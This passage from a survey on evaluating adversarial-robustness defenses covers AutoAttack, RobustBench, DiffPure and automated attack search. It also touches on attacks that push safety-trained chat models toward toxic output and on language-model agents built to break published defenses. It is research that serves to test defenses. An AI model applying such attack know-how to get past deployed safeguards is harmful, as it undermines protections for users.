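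For language models, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) used exhaustive search instead of planting. Two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had rarely made a safety-trained chat model produce toxic text. To find out whether the attacks were weak, the study built test cases on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. It tried up to a million short token sequences in front of a prompt and recorded which rare next words they produced, so each recorded word was a target known to be reachable. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the attacks could control ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The study conjectured that better attacks would succeed, and the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues published in 2025 fit that prediction.

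Exhaustive search has an advantage over planting because it finds adversarial examples of the real model. For images, it can cover only a tiny part of the perturbation budget. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) restrict the search to between one and six directions, try every point on a grid (nine values in each of six directions makes 531,441 points), and run PGD within the same directions. If the grid search finds adversarial examples where PGD doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading.

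They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All and an undefended network. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found, counting only images that at least one method found to be vulnerable.

| Method | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

The gap between PGD and the grid is large with one start and small with 20, although with 20 starts in six directions PGD still reached only 83% against the grid's 100%. PGD could also do well in six directions but badly in all 3,072, where its path looks quite different.

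The grid search works only on deterministic defenses, so Lucas and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers in randomized ones. This changed the measured robustness very little for two of the three defenses they converted. For DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, using a single fixed noise pattern lowered accuracy from 88% to 67%, so testing the fixed version would not fully test the published defense.

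Researchers have used the indicators mostly as a supplement. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) ran them alongside AutoAttack to check its PGD results, and says they cover all failures known to date. This is a stronger claim than Pintor and colleagues make, and it overlooks inconsistent losses, which Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2020. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a detector, discusses two of the six failures. It reports that its results held up when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 40, and argues that its adaptive attack covers every component because all of them are differentiable. A differentiable component is easier to include in a loss, but an adaptive attack can still aim at the wrong target, as one did against Asymmetrical Adversarial Training.

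Several of the researchers who proposed the indicators later tested many attack implementations. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its results for 102 attacks on nine networks. The benchmark gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and plots accuracy against perturbation budget. It combines the best results at each budget into one curve and scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. AutoPGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A designer who downloads a weak version could therefore overestimate a defense even in a well-designed evaluation.

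The scores depend on which attacks were compared, because nobody knows the true minimum for most of these networks. They are also averages over existing models, so a high score makes an attack a sensible first choice against a new defense but doesn't show that it is strong enough for that defense.

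## Can a standard or automated attack replace one built for the defense?

After breaking thirteen defenses in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated and always require careful and appropriate tuning to a ...". Some of their strategies worked on more than one defense, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

This is good evidence that an attack run the same way on every model can't replace one built for the defense. It is weaker evidence against a program that tries many strategies and keeps the best, or one that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it. Researchers have since tried all of these.

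### Four attacks with fixed settings

In March 2020, a month after that paper appeared, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had seen researchers try to follow the 2019 guidelines and still evaluate their defenses poorly. They thought the field lacked an automatic test that needs no tuning for each new defense. Their test, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model and dataset.

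| Attack | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size |
| AutoPGD with a logit-ratio loss | The same search, run once for each of nine wrong classes | Vanishing cross-entropy gradients, and pursuing the wrong class |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class | Some gradient masking that defeats PGD |
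| Square | Random search on the model's scores, up to 5,000 queries | Gradients that are useless altogether |

Ordinary PGD uses one step size for the whole run. Croce and Hein found that the result depends heavily on the step size and that the loss often stops rising after a few steps, so a long run can be as weak as a short one. AutoPGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, the first check comes after step 22, and the gaps between checks then shrink from 19 steps to 6. AutoPGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far.

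AutoPGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. It lost mainly on models that mask gradients, where a constant step of 2ε happened to work best.

The second attack in the table fixes a problem with cross-entropy. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. The model assigns that class a probability of 0.95, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiply all the logits by 100 and the model makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. A designer could produce this effect by accident. Croce and Hein therefore used a loss that doesn't depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

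$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z_y* is the logit of the correct class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The example gives −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the result. Like the margin loss, this loss is positive only when the model is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class at a time.

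AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where theirs was 0.03 points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

No single attack in the suite would have been enough. The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack. The last column shows the result of a separate re-evaluation described earlier.

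| Defense | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Separate re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | – |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 45.1 |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | Under 0.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 0.16 |

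Adversarial interpolation training is the strongest case in the table for using a standard suite. The 2018 sanity checks had shown no clear sign of masking in that defense. AutoAttack, which is not tailored to the defense, reduced its accuracy more than Ma and colleagues' two-stage attack did, though the two teams may not have tested the same trained copy.

The last row shows the opposite. AutoAttack cut k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy well below what its designers had claimed, but only to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues, who had looked at why the gradient was misleading, cut it to almost zero. Someone reading only AutoAttack's combined figure would think the defense gave some protection. There is a warning sign in the separate figures, because Square, which uses no gradients, did better than all three gradient attacks.

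Croce and Hein also built a version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses. It averages 20 gradients at each AutoPGD step, as EOT does, and omits FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. This version reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 18.2%, or 26.3% with adversarial training. The custom attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to between 13% and 15%, or 32% with adversarial training. The teams may have attacked different versions of the model, but the standard suite was clearly competitive with the custom attack.

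Croce and Hein do not call AutoAttack the ultimate attack. They recommend it as a minimal test for any new defense.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Before standard attack suites, most papers tested their own defense with their own attack, so readers could not tell whether higher robust accuracy meant a better defense or a weaker attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They run the suite themselves on each submitted model at fixed budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds undefended models for comparison, still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

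The leaderboard admits only some kinds of model:

- The gradient has to be nonzero in general. Rounding the input can make it zero, and an evaluator then needs either a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardize because somebody has to fit it to the defense.
- The model has to be deterministic. EOT often works on random models but not always. A random model may also answer differently each time it sees the same image, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
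- The model may not run an optimization loop at test time. Differentiating through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attacks on these defenses usually need a combination of hand-made losses.

Thermometer encoding, ME-Net and Defense-GAN would all be ineligible for the standard test. Croce and colleagues, who built the test, write that no standard evaluation works across the excluded techniques, so each defense needs its own time-consuming, tailored attack. They therefore agree with Tramèr and colleagues about these defenses, but say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable standard evaluation appears.

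Even for eligible models, RobustBench supplements AutoAttack's result with other evaluations. AutoAttack raises a flag when its result may be unreliable, and the maintainers then run adaptive attacks and invite others to do so. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in the paper, all trained with variants of adversarial training, this was 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure (66.56% against 66.58% for the top model). The models' designers got these lower figures by adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack, so the two sets of attacks were similar. The small gap still suggests that AutoAttack is close to what standard methods can achieve on adversarially trained networks.

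Another weakness of a fixed test like AutoAttack is that designers can run it repeatedly during development and keep whichever changes raise the score. A change can raise the score by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for AutoAttack's four attacks to find, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Croce and colleagues cite this risk of over-adaptation as a reason for inviting adaptive attacks.

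### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robustness near the top of the leaderboard without adversarial training. For CIFAR images, the defense feeds its network noisy copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with a random shift and small changes in contrast and color. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers each make their own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer usually leaves the earlier layers unaffected, so when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the layers still classify it as a dog.

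CrossMax combines these predictions in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate by being very confident.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives the class.
3. For each class, use the third-highest remaining score.

CrossMax uses the third-highest score for each class, an idea taken from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This also makes the model hard to attack with gradients. Suppose four layers give "cat" scores of 0, −1, −2 and −2.1. CrossMax uses −2, and the gradient comes mostly through the layer that produced it. If a small change to the image raises −2.1 to −1.9, another layer supplies the third-highest score and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this "cat-and-mouse-like setup" as a benefit, but it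 resembles the switching that misled gradient attacks on k-Winners-Take-All.

Without adversarial training, the defense's best models kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models. The leaders on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the defense's accuracy to about 78% and 51%. RobustBench's rules exclude the defense because it is randomized, and the comparison mixed scores from two different versions of AutoAttack.

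The 72% also rests on only 128 images. For the CIFAR-100 model, the same table lists 40.63% accuracy after the first AutoPGD attack and 37.32% after the second, both well below the headline 48.16%. The likely reason is that an image that fooled the model during the attack may not fool it again when the model draws new noise for the final count. This difficulty of definition led RobustBench to exclude random models.

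#### What a tailored attack found

Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its designers' public code. Under AutoAttack, their models had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. These models were smaller than the best ones the designers reported, which had not been released.

They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of sharp spikes. When they fixed the random numbers, the spikes disappeared but a large local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws smoothed the surface on a large scale. A naive gradient attack on the full defense therefore had little hope, and they changed the attack one part at a time, testing on 100 images:

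| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer the images to the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, up to 100 random draws per step, and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each image, including a separate AutoPGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

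Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its extra steps made up for some of the noise. The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from leaving out CrossMax, a choice specific to this defense. The separate AutoPGD attack also left out CrossMax and used EOT. Its budget was 3ε for the first 30% of steps, 2ε for the next 30%, and ε for the rest, to find a promising direction before the limit tightened. AutoPGD's software includes this schedule but leaves it off by default.

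None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defense now mainly requires applying known techniques rigorously "until the defense breaks (or one fails after exhausting all attempts)". This process sounds easier to automate than the 2020 paper by Tramèr, the senior researcher on Zhang's team, had suggested.

Stanislav Fort disputed the size of the break. The first version of the re-evaluation had reported accuracy near zero, but its attack exceeded the perturbation limit by mistake. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured a change of 83/255 in one image and found that the code could reach 160/255. Using his own attacks, which respected the limit, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model, a result he called preliminary. That is higher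 than Zhang and colleagues' corrected 14% but less than half of the 48% measured with AutoAttack, so both sides agree that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what the picture shows. At a lecture he showed two attacked images with a short list of classes, and most of the audience chose the same wrong label as the model. Such images would not be adversarial examples in the usual sense. Two images are very little evidence, though, and Zhang and colleagues found only some of their own perturbations interpretable.

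The bug in the first re-evaluation is a point in favor of standard suites. Hardly anyone has checked the code of a new attack written for one defense, whereas many researchers run and inspect AutoAttack. But popular code can also contain errors, and Pintor and colleagues found a PGD mistake in four attack libraries.

### Zero gradients in an undefended network

Standard attacks can also fail on networks that have no defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that could read paper ballots in American elections. Each classifier takes a 40-by-50-pixel image of one bubble and predicts whether a voter has filled it in. In their scenario, the attacker is a compromised ballot printer who adds faint patterns that make empty bubbles count as marked.

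Mahmood and colleagues trained several models in the ordinary way and attacked them with PGD, AutoPGD and MIM. The attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, which included the widely used VGG-16 and ResNet-20. Some accuracy remained even when the attacker could change the image without limit. They traced the problem to numerical instability, because the computer rounded the gradients to zero during the attack, although the networks had trained to high accuracy.

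AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss was designed to prevent this kind of failure, but it needs at least three classes because it divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The classifier here had only two, "marked" and "blank". Mahmood and colleagues modified the loss to work with two classes, and the attacks then succeeded. They describe the modified loss as an untargeted version of the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the logits directly.

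Any specialist could make this small change, but someone first had to notice that the attacks were failing, find out why, and know which part of the standard loss to replace. The clue came from a sanity check on unbounded attacks, which is as useful for a standard suite as for a custom attack. Mahmood and colleagues also printed and scanned the attacked ballots, which weakened the attacks considerably. They concluded that some attacks could still affect a close race, because a 5% success rate is enough in certain elections.

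### Searching for an attack automatically

An evaluator can let a program choose the loss and method. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observe that adaptive attacks consist of reusable building blocks. Their program searches a space made of these blocks for attacks on a previously unseen defense.

An automated search might work because most of the successful attacks in the 2020 case studies combined a known loss, a known optimizer and a choice of how to handle one awkward component. Five losses, five optimizers and four ways to handle a component that blocks the gradient would give 100 attacks, few enough to try on a small batch of images. The program can rank the attacks by how many labels they flip. Attacks that use an inconsistent loss would flip few labels and rank low, so they would waste computing time without misleading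 anyone.

Yao and colleagues tested their tool on 24 defenses. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks. For the others, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's or slightly stronger. This weakens the 2020 claim, since the tool adapted to each defense without a person designing each attack.

A tie between the search and AutoAttack is harder to interpret. Both may have come close to the model's true robustness, or the attack that would have worked may have needed a building block that neither had. For example, a search could find logit matching, which broke The Odds are Odd, only if its search space already included feature matching. Feature matching was known in 2020, so a large enough set of blocks could have included it. Other attacks depended on facts about one defense, such as which term in the generative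 classifiers' class score mattered.

### Language-model agents

A language model that can read a defense's code might notice such facts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one can break published defenses by itself. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the people behind the 2020 claim, worked on it. The language model acts as an agent, meaning it can run programs, edit files and choose its next action. The agent receives the defense's paper and source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images that stay within the budget. A short program can check the result, so the score does not depend on anyone's judgment of the method.

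Carlini and colleagues filtered 612,495 preprints down to 211 papers that proposed reasonably different defenses and had published code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, often because it needed outdated software. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course that reimplements published defenses as simply as possible so that students can practice breaking them.

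A defense counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. When Carlini and colleagues simply asked three models to write an attack, none succeeded, even with eight attempts. They then built an agent that works in four stages: it runs the defense correctly, makes it differentiable, gets a single-step attack working, and extends that attack to PGD. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model completed at each stage.

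| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defense | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real implementations. (The paper reports six of 51 in its text and nine in a caption.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real implementations, 11 of 51 (21%), but fewer of the exercises, 13 of 24 (54%).

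Many of the failures had little to do with designing attacks. Even the best model could not run 20 of the 51 defenses in the required form, often because the code changed the image with complicated operations outside the neural network library. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library. The models kept calling functions that this version lacks.

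Other failures involved gradient masking more directly. In one case, the model wrapped a non-differentiable operation and gave it a gradient function that returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless to an attacker. When a single-step attack worked but PGD failed because the defense masked its gradients, no model correctly identified a fix. Giving the model the paper that described the defense did not help, and neither did giving it the paper that had already broken the defense.

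Results vary widely by defense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the accuracy of one Mixup Inference model from 93.4% to 1.9%, and that of the first listed version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1%. The language models' training data may have included published attacks on both defenses. The best attack on a second version of Sabre left accuracy at 99.2%, compared with 99.4% on clean images. The best agent lowered the accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere from 85.2% to 83.7%, although Zhang and colleagues had lowered it to about 11% using only familiar techniques.

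Probably no attacker, human or not, could score 100% on this benchmark, because several of the 51 implementations are variants of adversarial training that have some real robustness. One is TRADES, which had 85.4% accuracy on clean images, so an attack would have to push it below 42.7% to count as a success. AutoAttack left a TRADES model with 53.08%. The success rate on real code therefore understates the share of breakable defenses that the agents broke.

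The 21% figure probably understates what automation can do now, because the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025 and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks. Carlini and colleagues expected fast progress, citing SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, where scores had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year. Better programming skills should reduce the failures with old libraries and unfamiliar code. It is less clear how fast agents will learn to recognize that an attack has the wrong objective, since the four stages end with a working PGD attack and do not test for that separately.

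A successful attack by an agent is as convincing as one by a person, because anyone can run the altered images through the defense and measure how far they are from the originals. When an agent fails, a stronger attack might still succeed, as with any failed attack, and the evaluator also has to check whether the agent got the defense to run.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, combines more than 50 attacks with a quick screening step that looks for gradient masking before the attacks that need more compute. It lists the reliability of fixed attack suites as a contested question, and for agents it still cites the 2025 figures of 75% and 13%. Talluri reports that the screening step was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure doesn't show how many models with masked gradients the step missed, which is the more dangerous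 error when someone uses the result to support a claim of robustness.

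## Does surviving an adaptive attack show that a defense is robust?

A failed adaptive attack, like any other failed attack, gives only an upper bound on a defense's robustness. How close the bound is to the truth depends on the attackers' skill, how long they tried and whether their code was correct. Many researchers still treat an adaptive attack as the decisive test. On the strong version of this view, a defense must be robust if people who understand it attack it with full knowledge and fail. DiffPure, a defense that several teams have attacked in turn, is a good test of that view.

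### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean images before an ordinary classifier sees them. DiffPure starts by mixing the image *x* with random noise ξ:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\xi$$

The time *t*\* sets the amount of noise. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.1. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and the usual noise schedule, this means multiplying the image by about 0.95 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.063, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker can make. The diffusion model then removes the noise in dozens of small steps and fills in plausible detail.

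Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the original. That bound is smallest when there is no purification, so it limits how much DiffPure can damage an image but doesn't show that DiffPure removes the attacker's change. The case for robustness therefore depended on experiments.

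### The designers' own attack

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step. Software normally stores all the intermediate results, but with dozens of passes through a large network, they don't fit in memory. Nie and colleagues noted that designers of earlier purification defenses had avoided this problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients. They chose the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation that runs from the cleaned image back to the noisy one. This method recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them.

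They combined these gradients with AutoAttack, averaged them over 20 random draws at each step, and tested only 512 images because the attack required so much computation. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra training data. BPDA with EOT was a weaker attack and left accuracy at 81.40%, as expected if the full gradients were better than approximate ones.

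When they made the denoising deterministic, robust accuracy was 39.86%, although clean accuracy was slightly higher than before. They concluded that randomness helps the defense, but in hindsight it could also have been hampering the attack.

### What the re-evaluations found

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the accuracy of the gradients. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but a computer solves the equation in finite steps, which introduces errors that distort the gradient. Nie and colleagues had said that their gradient would be close to the true one if the solver's error was small. For the gradient only, Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising loop with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and is short enough to differentiate directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws per step,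 or 4,000 gradients per image.

| Gradients through DiffPure | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 74.38% | 70.64% (the designers' result) |
| Surrogate loop | 46.84% | 63.60% |

With the adjoint gradients, AutoAttack looks like the stronger attack, though the top row mixes results from two teams. With better gradients, PGD is stronger by almost 17 points. A designer who compared the two attacks before fixing the gradients would probably have kept AutoAttack.

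Lee and Kim found the same fault in the evaluation of SODEF, one of the test-time defenses that Croce and colleagues had re-evaluated. Direct gradients lowered SODEF's accuracy to 49.28%, below the 53.69% of its classifier alone. Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for purification defenses. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also chose PGD with EOT, noting that AutoAttack's version for randomized models is sometimes less effective than its standard version.

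Other teams then worked on computing the exact gradient, usually by checkpointing, which stores only the image at each denoising step and recomputes the rest one step at a time. *DiffAttack* (2023) did this in segments and added a second loss that pushes the denoising process off course. *ADBM* (2024) used plain PGD with checkpointing, many steps and many random draws. This attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% under the designers' attack and 51.13% under Lee and Kim's in the same setting.

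Kassis and colleagues then examined the checkpointing code that other teams had used, and report faults in all of it. One implementation rounded the time values, so the diffusion model could run at slightly different times on the backward pass than on the forward pass. Most attacks had also averaged too few random draws, because the software processed them one at a time.

After fixing these faults, they measured 48.05% accuracy with only ten attack steps. That is far below some earlier figures but above the 45.83% in *ADBM*. With 256 test images, the sampling error is about three points, so the two results are consistent. For an attacker who gets a single random purification, the estimates seem to have settled between 45% and 51%.

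They also tested refinements that others had designed specifically for diffusion purification, including the extra loss from *DiffAttack*. With correct gradients, AutoAttack left a majority-vote version of DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy, with or without the extra loss. Another specialized attack fooled it on three more of the 256 images. An attacker using faulty gradients might have credited these refinements with gains that came from working around the faults.

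Broken gradients caused a larger error in the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a later defense that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The gradient reaches the input only through this guidance, and computing it requires second derivatives, which the software leaves out by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% under a majority vote.

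### What counts as fooling a random defense

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the same image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Most of the early evaluations purified the final adversarial image once and recorded the result. Kassis and colleagues argue that one run is not enough to measure how often the image fools the model.

Suppose an attacked image gets a wrong label on 10% of runs. The defense will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A spammer can retry like this, but a login system may lock an attacker out after a few failures, so the threat model has to include the number of tries.

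| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy left | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.64% | – |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84% | Replaced inaccurate adjoint gradients, and AutoAttack with PGD and EOT |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% | Exact gradients, more steps and more draws |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.05% | Fixed errors in the gradient code |
| The same, any error in 10 purifications counts | 17.19% | Allowed the attacker to retry |
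| The same, majority vote of 10 | 39.45% | Strengthened the defense |

The classifiers and image samples differ somewhat between rows. The 17.19% measures a different quantity from the one Nie and colleagues measured, so it is not a better estimate of theirs. The majority vote changes the defense and recovers part of the robustness, but requires ten times as much computation.

Inaccurate gradients also overstate robustness the most under the majority vote. BPDA with the identity function left 72.27% accuracy under the vote, almost 33 points more than exact gradients did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the identity is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier because, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, the purifier makes large, structured changes even to clean images.

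Kassis and colleagues then reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% or less, even with majority voting, by making smooth changes that alter neighboring pixels together. They limited these changes with a measure of perceived similarity instead of a norm. The changes can exceed 8/255, so the result doesn't refute a claim of robustness within that budget. But Nie and colleagues had also claimed that DiffPure defends against unseen kinds of attack, and this result counts against that claim.

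They offer a theorem to explain why diffusion purification fails. It shows that following the averaged gradient through the purifier makes a wrong label more likely, by steering the purifier as well as the classifier. It doesn't show that an attack can reach a wrong label within a given perturbation budget, so the evidence that the defense breaks still comes from the experiments.

### Compression with realistic reconstructions

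*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes a purification defense that has held up better against its own designers' attacks. The defense compresses an image, decompresses it and classifies the result. Ordinary compression is designed to stay close to the original pixels. Some newer neural compressors are also trained for realism, meaning that their outputs should look like natural photographs, even if the texture of leaves or fur has to be invented. Räber and colleagues think that realism keeps images within the range of images the classifier was trained on, while the invented details cover up the attacker's changes.

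They could test this directly with CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable realism setting. On ImageNet at 4/255, ten steps of PGD left the high-realism version with 35.88% accuracy. They then tried several adaptive attacks. Two used BPDA, one with the identity function and the other with a network trained to imitate the compressor. A third ignored the classifier and tried to make the compressor distort the image. A fourth computed gradients at a different realism setting from the one in use. Only the fourth lowered accuracy further than PGD, and only slightly, to 34.50%.

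They also give two reasons to think this isn't gradient masking. Accuracy falls close to zero at large budgets, and attacks work better with true gradients than with approximate ones. Another compressor in the study, Hyperprior, does mask gradients. Its accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD at 4/255, but 48.76% under a black-box attack and 0.98% under BPDA with the imitation network. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers did not weaken PGD.

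But ten steps were too few for CRDR, as their own longer runs on 5,000 images show:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

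Clean accuracy was 46.14% with low realism and 62.02% with high realism. After 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version 17%. So realism makes this attack harder, but the remaining robustness is about half of that measured with ten steps. The attack has nearly converged at 4/255, but less so at 8/255.

Success at large budgets is also weak evidence against masking, because an attack with a badly chosen objective can succeed there and still miss adversarial examples at small budgets. Räber and colleagues measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image and got similar values for compression with low and high realism, 0.33 and 0.32, against 0.05 for the classifier without compression. They conclude that realism adds no masking. However, the higher values with compression suggest that compression itself adds some, which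 they partly concede.

Putting CRDR in front of the 11 best models from RobustBench lowered the accuracy of every one. Croce and colleagues found much the same with test-time defenses in 2022. If realistic compression removed adversarial changes in general, it should have helped at least some of these models. Nobody seems to have published an outside attack on the high-realism defense, so it has resisted only its designers' attacks to date.

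Räber and colleagues also attacked an improved purifier that Lee and Kim had proposed after breaking DiffPure. Lee and Kim had tested it only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 20%. Few people had tried this, perhaps because the purifier needed over an hour for 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

Simpler transformations are still weak in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on AI agents that read web-shop pages. Against attackers who knew the defense, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than its margins of error.

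### Who has to prove what

Someone who doubts a robustness claim normally has to break the defense to be taken seriously. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should instead fall on those who claim the defense is robust. They compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. If someone claims to have proved that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly, a critic can say "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9" without having to show that P = NP. Likewise, a defense should be considered not robust until its evaluation gives good reason to think otherwise.

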